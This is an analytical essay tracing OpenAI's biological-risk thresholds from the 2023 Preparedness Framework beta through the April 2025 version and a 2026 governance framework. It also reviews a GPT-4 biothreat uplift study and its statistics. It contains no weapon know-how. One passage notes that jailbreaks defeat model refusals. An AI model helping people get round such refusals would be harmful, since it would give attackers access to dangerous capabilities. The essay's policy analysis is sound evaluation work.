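# OpenAI's biological risk thresholds from the 2023 Preparedness Framework to the April 2025 version

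## The first biological risk scale, December 2023

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its AI models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and restricting the models that have them. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023. It defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people, and this included existential risk. The beta applied until 15 April 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has rewritten definitions.

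The beta framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (a model's capacity to act, spread and improve itself without people) and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). Biological weapons had no separate category. OpenAI would grade a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, and a rise in any one was enough to trigger the restrictions.

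In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced the Preparedness team behind the document, led by Aleksander Mądry, and promised a policy on evaluations, protective actions and oversight. Twelve days before the beta came out, Mądry described its purpose to a US Senate forum. According to the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions.

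The public sees those measurements mostly in system cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models to describe the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), which is typical of the beta period, lists a grade for each of the four categories, with the beta's rules on release and further development underneath. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards share safety metrics at launch, while a separate web page gets periodic updates. OpenAI still issues the cards, and its *Deployment safety* page lists several for its GPT-6 models.

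Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated set of other tools, called the baseline. If people with only the internet average 5 points out of 10 on a task, and similar people with the internet and a model average 6, the uplift is one point over an internet baseline. OpenAI explained why it measures risk this way in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study it published six weeks after the beta. Earlier work had shown that models like GPT-4 could produce information relevant to biological threats, but the internet contains plenty of such information too, so a model's ability to produce it doesn't show whether the model makes anyone more dangerous.

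### Who decides

Four bodies take part in grading a model. The Preparedness team runs the evaluations and writes a monthly report. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the team had four people at launch, including Mądry, and planned to grow to 15 or 20. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel from across the company, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision. The board of directors automatically receives the documentation and can reverse the decision, a power of some significance in December 2023, a month after CEO Sam Altman was fired and rehired.

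A change of grade follows the same process as any other decision, so the people who run the biological tests propose a grade and leadership makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI stated that leadership can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster."

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the board's explicit override but objected that the structure treats decisions to proceed and to halt alike. He would have required all four bodies to approve a risky release, and cited the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but not block it. The beta provides for independent audits of the evaluations and for access so that external researchers and governments can test the models. But OpenAI let the Safety Advisory Group, leadership or the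 board decide how often to hold audits, and an auditor cannot stop a release.

### The four CBRN levels

OpenAI gave each level a definition and a rationale. The lowest level, Low, applies to a model whose information on creating CBRN threats has "comparable utility to existing resources," such as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI reasoned that such a model hardly changes the status quo. A model could therefore provide a good deal of alarming material about weapons and still be Low, as long as a library or search engine would be just as useful.

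A model reaches Medium when it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to existing experts in an advanced, CBRN-related field, increasing their ability to create a known threat (one that already exists and is documented in the literature). The help might be tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that written protocols tend to leave out), information about suppliers or plans for distribution. OpenAI reasoned that a model may teach critical information faster than existing resources do, or explain variations on a step more flexibly. It still considered the added risk modest because experts already have the knowledge and a reputation, which presumably gives them something to lose.

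A model reaches High if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector, meaning a new agent or means of attack. OpenAI acknowledged that such a threat might be weak but considered it a leading indicator of catastrophic novel threats, against which vaccines and other defenses would be much weaker or would not exist. The second is that the model gives meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI described this as a major increase in accessibility that calls for drastic action, especially for biological and chemical weapons, whose material requirements are easier to meet.

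A model is rated Critical if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that an expert can use it to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector, comparable to a new agent in Class A, the top tier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) ranking of biological agents. The second is that its assistance enables anyone to create a known threat. The third is that someone can connect it to tools and equipment and have it complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI justified the rating by writing that a new agent with the mortality and transmissibility of Class A could cause millions of deaths, that enabling anyone to create a known threat would extend access as widely as possible, and that automation would make attacks possible on an unprecedented scale.

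The conditions differ in who gets the help, what they make with it, and how much of the work the model does itself.

| Level and condition | Who is helped | What is made | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unspecified | Unspecified | Informs about as well as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | Existing expert | Known threat | Gives meaningfully improved assistance |
| High, novelty | Expert | Novel threat vector | Enables development |
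| High, access | Anyone with basic training | CBRN threat, without the word "known" | Gives meaningfully improved assistance |
| Critical, novelty | Expert | Highly dangerous novel threat vector | Enables development |
| Critical, access | Anyone | Known threat | Gives meaningfully improved assistance |
| Critical, automation | No one needed for the work itself | Regulated or novel threat | Completes the full cycle alone |

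The Medium grade covers an expert making a known threat, and the grade can rise from there in two directions. It rises to High if someone with only an introductory course could make the threat, and to Critical if someone with no training could. For an expert, the grade is High if the threat is novel and Critical if it is novel and highly dangerous. OpenAI's January 2024 study calls these two directions "increased access" and "increased novelty."

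The scale has no step between assistance and complete autonomy. A model that carried out most of a synthesis but needed a person for a few stages would not meet the automation condition. Its grade would then depend on who that person was and what they were using it to make. OpenAI's rationale warns about "significantly automating" the cycle, but its definition requires the model to complete all of it.

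### How much the wording leaves open

OpenAI did not put a number on "meaningfully improved," so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same test results showed a meaningful improvement. In the same document, the Medium level for cybersecurity gives a numerical example, a model that more than doubles an operator's speed on key tasks, but nothing comparable appears under CBRN.

The baseline is also imprecise. The definition of Low mentions textbooks and search engines, and the rationale for Medium refers to "existing resources," but OpenAI attached no date to them. Search engines improve, and by late 2023 people could also consult other companies' chatbots. If those count as existing resources, a new model has to be more capable each year to reach the same risk level, even if the text stays the same.

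The access conditions combine a relative test, whether people do better with the model than without it ("improved assistance"), with an absolute one, whether a person can ultimately make a weapon ("enables"). Medium depends almost entirely on the relative test, since an expert's ability only has to increase. For High, a student's score on a written task could double while the student remained far from able to produce a weapon. The definition does not make clear whether such a result counts toward High, which matters a great deal when the evidence consists of written answers.

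thezvi raised a different complaint, that High and Critical are too close together to be worth distinguishing on two of the three axes. He called the CBRN thresholds "a bit of a mess." On access, he argued that someone with GPT-4 and a digital textbook could get through the relevant parts of an introductory biology course, and that perhaps a few billion people could do it in six months, so a model that helps the student soon helps anyone. On novelty, he guessed that a model able to produce one new threat during testing could produce a highly dangerous one in the hands of a dedicated expert. Only full automation struck him as clearly a separate level. The point about access seems right as far as book knowledge goes. It is weaker if a course also gives a student time in a laboratory, though OpenAI's example does not mention laboratory work. The overlap has practical consequences too, because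 High and Critical carry different restrictions.

### Scores before and after safety measures

OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on each model with and without safety measures, giving it a post-mitigation and a pre-mitigation score, respectively, in every category.

The pre-mitigation score was meant to reflect the "worst known case." Testers would use base models with tailored prompts, as well as versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse. Refusals can mask a model's capabilities, so OpenAI gave the experts in its January 2024 study a "helpful-only" model, a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered risky biological questions directly. The beta called for testing before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

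Mitigations could include training the model to refuse, removing material from its training data or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. It could therefore keep developing a model that was still High after mitigation, but could not release it. The limit on development had an exception for work that enhances safety.

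OpenAI could still release a model graded High before mitigation. For example, a model would be graded High if, with its refusals switched off, it would enable someone with one biology course to create a known threat. OpenAI could deploy that model if refusals and restricted access lowered its grade to Medium. The beta describes a similar scenario for persuasion, in which the Safety Advisory Group accepts a High grade, leadership approves a plan to reduce the risk, and repeated tests and an outside audit confirm the reduction before release.

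If a model's pre-mitigation score was High or above, OpenAI committed to harden its security against theft of the model, since a thief with the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can get around refusals and access limits. For a Critical score, it also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

thezvi thought the development rule came too late. If a company trains a model until it is Critical and then stops, the company now owns a Critical model. He wanted OpenAI to halt as soon as further development might carry a model over the line before mitigation. The beta partly anticipates him, because its restrictions apply to a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach a level as well as to one that has reached it. In another worked scenario, a new prompting technique leads the team to predict Critical cybersecurity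 risk within six months, and training may not continue until mitigations are in place. But those mitigations would allow the training to resume, and a model that is Critical underneath could still result. On that point the disagreement stands.

### The illustrative scorecard

OpenAI planned to record the grades on a frequently updated scorecard, and the beta includes a sample with CBRN graded Low before and after mitigation. OpenAI cautioned that all the details were illustrative and not based on real evaluations, but the sample is the only part of the beta that indicates what evidence for a CBRN grade would look like.

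The main test compares people who have a search engine and a GPT model with people who have only the search engine. One group of participants would be post-PhD professionals trained in genetics, virology or microbiology, and another would be undergraduates with some coursework in the same fields. Both would write development instructions for an agent in the CDC's Class B, a tier below Class A, and graders would assess accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI envisioned similar tests for chemical, nuclear and radiological threats, along with a smaller test of whether the model makes certain suppliers easier to find. In the example given, the risk is rated Low because the model doesn't improve either group's instructions.

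OpenAI printed placeholders instead of results, with "X% vs X%" for no difference and "<X% more" in the supplier test. This is reasonable in a sample, but it shows only what zero uplift looks like, not how much uplift would make a model Medium or High. The professionals correspond to the expert in the Medium definition, and the undergraduates to the person with basic training in High. No group represents "anyone," and no test has a model operate equipment by itself. Innovation scores are the closest thing to a measure of novelty, but a new way of making a known agent is not the same as a new agent.

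In its January 2024 study, which used a similar design, OpenAI acknowledged that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat and that the evaluation did not test whether anyone could physically build one. Before that study, thezvi had relayed the view of Gunn, a PhD biologist, that the proposed evaluations were nonsense and looked as if no scientist had contributed to them. In thezvi's view this was too harsh, because OpenAI had not meant the document as a laboratory procedure, but he agreed that the ambiguities needed fixing.

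In the beta framework, OpenAI called its thresholds from Medium through Critical "speculative" and said it would keep refining them as research progressed. It made the Preparedness team responsible for suggesting changes. Any proposal would go to the Safety Advisory Group with the evidence for and against it, and then to leadership for a decision.

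## What the April 2025 definitions changed, clause by clause

OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025 with new definitions for the two biological levels it kept. Some changes make a level harder to reach by deleting one of several alternative conditions or narrowing what a condition covers. A model then needs more dangerous abilities before OpenAI has to treat it as High or Critical. Other changes make a level easier to reach, and a few could have either effect because the new wording is no more precise than the old.

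OpenAI announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and two clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. In version 2 itself, OpenAI explained that its models had so far been safe to deploy because of their limitations, but that the company was now "on the cusp of systems that can do new science."

| Clause | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Reaching the level is now |
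|---|---|---|---|
| High, novelty | An expert can develop "a novel threat vector" | Deleted | Harder |
| High, person helped | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field," such as an introductory biology course | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Unclear |
| High, thing made | "a CBRN threat" | "known biological or chemical threats" | Harder |
| High, kind of help | "meaningfully improved assistance," with no dated baseline | "meaningful counterfactual assistance," compared with tools available in 2021 | Easier or about the same, depending on how one reads the beta |
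| Critical, novelty | An expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Same condition | Unchanged |
| Critical, access | Anyone can create a known CBRN threat | Deleted | Harder |
| Critical, automation | Full cycle for a "regulated or novel CBRN threat" | Full cycle for a "regulated or novel biological threat" | Harder |
| Low and Medium | Two defined levels | Deleted | Not applicable |
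| Nuclear and radiological | Graded with the rest of CBRN | Research Category without levels | Impossible on these grounds |
| Chemistry tests | Separate tests in the sample scorecard | Biology tests stand in for them | Unclear |

Version 2 ends with a change log, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on it because it is incomplete. The log is indeed incomplete on the biological thresholds. Its twelve entries cover the removal of Low and Medium and the new treatment of nuclear and radiological risk, but omit both deleted conditions, the new description of the person helped and the 2021 baseline. Readers have to infer OpenAI's reasons for those omitted changes from its general definitions of High and Critical.

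### One kind of danger per level

In the beta, risk rose as people needed less training and as threats became newer, and both factors helped define High and Critical. Version 2 assigns each factor to a separate level. OpenAI now defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm," and Critical ones as those that present a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector." Making known weapons accessible to more people therefore falls under High, and creating new kinds of weapons falls under Critical.

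In 2023, thezvi complained that the beta's High and Critical levels were too close together on both access and novelty. That complaint no longer applies, because OpenAI removed High's novelty condition and Critical's access condition instead of moving the levels further apart.

The beta graded risk before and after safety measures, so good refusals could bring a model down from High to Medium. In version 2, the level describes what the model can do, so a model that reaches High stays High however reliably it refuses. OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. It called its earlier method, rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, a "flawed approach." AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, explained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the method is flawed because safeguards mostly work if a tester just asks the question, but users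 can get around them with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). thezvi saw no functional change, since under either version OpenAI can release a model with High capabilities once it considers the risk sufficiently reduced.

Version 2 also changes the scale of harm, keeping the beta's dollar figure but replacing "many individuals" with the death or grave injury of thousands of people. It isn't clear whether this affects the biological threshold. The definition of High mentions known threats of any size, but the description of the associated risk refers to "known reference-class threats," a term OpenAI doesn't define, so a known toxin that could injure a dozen people may or may not count.

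### Novel threats no longer count toward High

Under the beta, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat vector, even a weak one. Suppose a model helps a trained virologist create a new kind of agent that spreads poorly and kills few people. Under the beta, that model would have been High on that basis alone. In version 2, novel threats count only toward Critical and must be "highly dangerous," so the same model would fall below High unless it also gave novices enough help with known threats.

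The main drawback of this change is the loss of an early warning. OpenAI had justified the old condition by calling a weak novel threat a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, and version 2 has no substitute for it. A model's help to experts could improve from useless to almost Critical without the model ever reaching High. The next improvement would then take it straight to Critical, skipping the stage at which OpenAI would have had to add safeguards.

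This could happen only if a model had one ability without the other. A general-purpose chatbot that can help an expert invent a new agent can probably also explain known ones to a novice, so it would still reach High by the remaining route. A specialized design model whose output only an expert can use is less likely to have both abilities. Earlier, thezvi guessed that a model able to produce one new threat in testing could produce a highly dangerous one for a dedicated expert. If he was right, OpenAI gave up little, because the old condition would have provided almost no advance notice.

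### Who the novice is and what the novice makes

Version 2 calls the person helped a "novice" and defines the word as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It gives no example to replace the beta's introductory biology course. The definition excludes people with no background at all, who could also be called novices in everyday speech.

The effect depends on how much background OpenAI has in mind. The more a person already knows, the less a model has to add for that person to succeed. If "technical background" means a biology degree or a year of laboratory work, High is easier to reach than it was when the reference person had taken one course. If it means roughly one course, nothing has changed. The new phrase might also cover people trained in neighboring fields, such as chemical engineers or hospital technicians, whom the beta's example does not suggest. Test designers have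 to decide who counts before recruiting participants, and the beta gave them more guidance.

OpenAI also narrowed the range of threats covered. It replaced "CBRN threat" with "known biological or chemical threats," which removes nuclear and radiological weapons. The word "known" probably makes no difference in practice. Read literally, it excludes a model that enables novices to make only novel threats, but it is hard to imagine a model that could guide a novice through inventing an agent but not through copying a documented one. The beta required a single threat, and a strict reader could take the plural "threats" in version 2 to require several, although OpenAI more likely meant threats of that kind in general.

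### A baseline from 2021

Version 2 requires the model's help to be "counterfactual," meaning that it must provide uplift over a baseline. That baseline is now unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The beta gave no date for its baseline. The tests in its sample scorecard implied that the baseline was ordinary web search without a chatbot, but by 2025 readers could also have taken "existing resources" to include the chatbots people already used.

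Suppose three groups of novices attempt the same task, and 10% succeed with 2021 tools, 25% with last year's chatbot and 30% with the new model.

- Against 2021 tools, the uplift is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points.
- Against last year's chatbot, the uplift is 30 − 25 = 5 percentage points.

If OpenAI considered 10 points meaningful (it has not published a figure), the new model would meet this part of the High definition with the first baseline but not with the second, even though its results would be the same.

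The gap widens over time. If each of the next four models adds another 5 points, half of the novices will succeed with the last one. A company that compares each model with its predecessor would find an uplift of 5 points every time and might never consider it meaningful. Measured against the fixed baseline of 2021 tools, the last model's uplift is 40 points.

Version 2 makes High much easier to reach if the beta's baseline is read as including earlier chatbots, but it changes little compared with the search-only tests in the sample scorecard. Search engines have improved since 2021, and many now display AI-written answers, so using the older ones as the baseline should raise the measured uplift slightly. "Unlimited access" may lower it slightly, because people with unlimited use of their tools will do better than people with only a few hours.

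OpenAI did not explain why it chose 2021. The closest it came to a reason is in its five criteria for tracking a risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new," and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is net new if nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI (the most advanced models). The year seems to represent the period before capable chatbots, which suits a policy meant to measure what AI adds to the danger.

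There is also a case for a moving baseline, because if last year's chatbot is still available to everyone, withholding the new model in the example prevents only the last 5 points of uplift. Another part of version 2 addresses this by letting OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Competitors' models can therefore affect OpenAI's safeguards, but they do not make the High threshold harder to reach.

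The choice of baseline year has a large effect, as thezvi noticed in the framework's category for AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures a model's help to its researchers in that category against their 2024 baseline. He argued that with a 2021 baseline, the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High, and he asked why OpenAI should use 2024.

A 2021 baseline is also hard to reproduce. Testers can forbid a control group from using chatbots, but they can't easily restore the search results of 2021 or undo what participants have since learned from AI. OpenAI doesn't explain how to handle either problem, so a real experiment would probably use present-day search with the AI features turned off.

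### How many novices have to succeed

AI Lab Watch objected that the definition of High does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The wording supports this objection, and version 2 is vaguer on this point than the beta. In the beta, the model "enables anyone with basic training" to create a threat, which could mean that practically every such person would succeed. In version 2, OpenAI moved "anyone" into the parenthesis that defines a novice. The word now determines only who counts as a novice, and the definition does not specify how many novices must succeed.

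In the invented results above, 30% of novices succeed with the model's help, an uplift of 20 points. If nearly all novices have to succeed, the model is far below High. If one in ten thousand is enough, novices with 2021 tools already exceed that share, and the decision depends only on whether 20 points is a "meaningful" difference.

OpenAI describes the risk as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors, which hints at what share of novices must succeed for a model to meet the threshold. The frequency of attacks depends on that share and on how many people try. If a thousand people tried, an uplift of 0.01 percentage points would produce an expected 0.1 additional successes, and an uplift of 20 points would produce 200. A small share could therefore matter if enough people tried, and requiring every novice to succeed would defeat the threshold's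 purpose. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people would try or say how large an increase is significant, so its description rules out only the extremes.

Version 2 provides for "indicative thresholds," test scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. These do not supply the missing number, because Version 2 lists none for biology and a score on a question set does not measure the share of novices who can make a weapon. OpenAI's staff may have a more precise standard in mind, but the published definition does not include it.

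### Critical without the access condition

The beta rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat. OpenAI deleted this condition, which makes Critical harder to reach. A model that met it would still be rated High, because it could also guide people with some training.

At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At the High level, it must protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but it can continue development. Under version 2, OpenAI could therefore keep improving a model that, without safeguards, would enable anyone to make a known biological weapon.

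This follows from the rule that Critical is for unprecedented threats. OpenAI measures the danger of a novel threat by comparing it with the CDC's Class A, whose agents are already known. A model that gives the whole public access to one of those agents is High, while a model that enables a single expert to create a comparable new threat is Critical. OpenAI apparently draws the line there because society has few safeguards against a novel agent, whereas vaccines or treatments may exist for a known one. That difference is real, but the number of people who could attack also affects the expected harm, and OpenAI doesn't explain why novelty should outweigh it. In the beta, it had considered maximum access serious enough for the top level.

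Version 2 keeps the condition on novel threats almost word for word. The automation condition, under which a model connected to equipment completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention, now applies only to biological threats. A model that independently completed the synthesis of a regulated chemical weapon would have been Critical under the beta but does not meet the automation condition in version 2, even though the category still includes chemical threats. OpenAI also dropped its explanation for the condition. In the beta, it warned that automation could allow attacks on an unprecedented scale, but the corresponding passage in version 2 covers only novel agents of Class A severity.

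thezvi wrote that the biological and chemical thresholds "have been strengthened" and that the definitions made more sense. The second judgment is easier to defend. Each level now has a clearer purpose, and the baseline has a date. But if "strengthened" means that OpenAI will have to act on less dangerous models, only the baseline clearly points that way, and only on one reading of the beta. Both deletions and the narrower automation condition point the other way.

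### The removal of Low and Medium

OpenAI wrote that it removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work." This is a fair description of the boundary between the two levels. The beta allowed OpenAI to deploy a model graded either Low or Medium after mitigation, so crossing that boundary triggered no restriction. The boundary between Medium and High did matter, and it remains as the threshold for High.

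Version 2 removed the Medium level, which covered a model that meaningfully improved an expert's ability to create a known threat. It also removed the High condition on novel threats. With both gone, an expert's results count only if the threat is new and highly dangerous. A model that saved a trained virologist months of work on a known agent would fall below High, as would a model no more useful than a textbook. OpenAI still publishes test results, and its announcement of version 2 describes a Capabilities Report as the new name for the Preparedness Scorecard, but readers no longer get a grade that summarizes how far a model has come.

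thezvi missed the two levels for this reason. He conceded that they might seem useless, because every OpenAI model was at least Low, everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released, and any decent model would be at least Medium by then. But the four levels had let him place models on a numerical scale on which 1 was Low and 4 Critical. He gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo a tentative 1.7 for CBRN, for example, and noted that he lacked enough information. The old scale also prompted people to ask how dangerous Medium was and what might change that.

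Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a harsher criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They argued that omitting the two levels encourages OpenAI's CEO to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm without additional safeguards, and they cited o1, which OpenAI had released with a Medium grade. But OpenAI released o1 under the beta, when the Medium level still existed, which weakens their claim about the revision. Version 2 continues an existing permission, though it makes that permission less visible because system cards no longer have to disclose that a model has reached Medium.

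### From CBRN to biology and chemistry

Nuclear and radiological capabilities are now a Research Category, OpenAI's term for an area that could lead to severe harm but doesn't meet all five criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for such areas and to share summaries where feasible. These areas have no High or Critical level. If a model did provide meaningful help with a nuclear or radiological threat, the listed response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

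OpenAI gave fuller reasons for this change than for most of the others. Basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but building a working weapon takes significant classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialized equipment that are difficult to obtain. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This is chiefly an argument about measurement, one of the five criteria, and doesn't imply that the harm would be small. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and will prioritize them in its research.

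OpenAI's argument is weaker for radiological weapons. OpenAI calls them a "related but distinct" risk, but the obstacles it lists are to building a nuclear bomb, and it doesn't separately explain why radiological threats cannot have their own threshold. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests those refusals. thezvi accepted the narrowing because he considers biology by far the largest of the four threats, and AI Lab Watch took no position.

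Chemistry remains in the tracked category, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. The beta's sample scorecard, by contrast, included a repeat of the search-engine comparison with people trained in chemistry.

This substitution could overstate or understate a model's chemical risk. A model that reaches High in the biological tests is also treated as High for chemistry, even if it offers only modest help there. A model that is dangerous in chemistry but mediocre in biology could go unnoticed. Biological results are probably informative about chemistry, since the two fields share some skills, such as planning experiments and diagnosing failures, but OpenAI cites no evidence in the framework on how informative they are.

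### How much the text obliges OpenAI to do

A precise threshold has limited force if OpenAI can disregard it. Coggins and colleagues examined this in version 2 using affordance analysis, which studies how an object makes some actions easier and others harder. They classified each passage by whether it demands an action, requests it, encourages it or allows it. In their scheme, nobody can work around a demand. They found that the framework requests evaluations of a few risks, including biological and chemical weapons, but demands no evaluations. OpenAI's CEO appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and can act without the group.

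Most of this was also true of the beta, although the beta called for leadership to consult the board about appointments to the group. Coggins and colleagues analyzed only version 2, so their findings do not show that the revision weakened OpenAI's obligations. Hardly any voluntary policy could meet their standard, because a company can always amend or ignore its own document. The findings are more useful for understanding the limits of what any change of wording can achieve. A stricter definition of High makes it more awkward for OpenAI to release a dangerous model, but does not prevent the release.

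AI Lab Watch judged the new structure more sensible than the old one but found the required standard of protection extremely vague. At High, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a requirement that could apply to any dangerous capability at any level. AI Lab Watch also noted that version 2 has less about forecasting than the beta and that outside evaluation now takes place only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. It called the new evaluation policy weaker but more honest than the beta's promise of independent audits, which it said OpenAI had ignored.

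### The same thresholds in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes Version 2's definitions. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

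The newer document sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats version 2's definition of High, including the 2021 baseline and the description of a novice. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical, and its automation condition still applies only to biology. Neither tier adds a minimum share of novices who must succeed.

Tier 1 brings back some of what OpenAI removed in 2025. It covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, which was roughly the old Low, and models that provide "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts," which was part of the old Medium. Because it combines the two, the document doesn't restore the distinction that thezvi regretted losing. The tiers may also leave a gap. A model that gives experts major uplift on a known threat exceeds "minor uplift," but it doesn't reach Tier 2 unless it also enables novices. It fits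 Tier 1 only if "lowers barriers" covers help of any size.

OpenAI also added examples to the tiers. The Tier 2 example is information that is similar to what a person would get from talking directly with a subject-matter expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, and that enables successful troubleshooting. This is the closest OpenAI comes in either document to describing High in practice. The example is arguably less demanding than the definition it illustrates, because a novice could receive expert-quality advice and still fail to make anything.

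The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI nevertheless uses the same biological wording for both. The CBRN category also includes nuclear and radiological threats by name, but the Tier 2 definition mentions only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its reasons for not being able to study nuclear weapons fully.

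Version 2 was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework's cybersecurity threshold to a new model. OpenAI had already announced a rewrite. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was revising the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked the decision to Astra's cybersecurity capabilities, not to biology. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early October. If it changes the biological definitions, it will also have to change Tiers 2 and 3 to keep the two frameworks consistent.

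## GPT-4o, scored Low in August 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats. The main test followed the design of a GPT-4 experiment that OpenAI had published in January. OpenAI documented the January experiment in much more detail, so it better shows what the company was measuring and how much a model of that generation helped people.

### The January 2024 experiment

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four arms of 25 people.

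Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, designed each task around a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and the median participant took about three hours.

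Graders scored the answers without knowing which arm they came from. They gave 1 to 10 points each for accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details those steps depend on) and innovation. Anyone who missed an early step earned no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. The table gives the average difference that access to GPT-4 made.

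| Measure | Experts, GPT-4 without refusals | Students, standard GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 points | +0.25 points |
| Completeness | +0.82 points | +0.41 points |
| Innovation | No trend, low scores throughout | No trend, low scores throughout |
| Time taken | No evidence of time saved | No evidence of time saved |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

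The completeness figures may partly reflect the length of the answers, since language models write long answers full of relevant details and people searching the web don't always write down everything they find.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on any measure, but this result depends on its correction for multiple comparisons. Making many comparisons will produce a few large differences by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the cutoff to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction, the difference would have been significant. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

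A rough calculation shows how much a small study can miss. The smallest true difference that a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is approximately (z + 0.84) × √(2/n), where n is the number of people per arm and z depends on the cutoff. With n = 25:

- At a cutoff of 0.05, (1.64 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.7 standard deviations.
- At a cutoff of 0.001, (3.09 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 1.1 standard deviations.

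If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, the stricter test would reliably detect only uplifts of about 2.2 points or more, and would usually miss a true uplift of one point. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and that significance tests guard against false alarms even though missing a real danger could be much worse.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it considered concerning. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every question, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift." "At most" seems too strong to me for a study of this size, since the true uplift could be larger than the measured one.

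### The students and "basic training"

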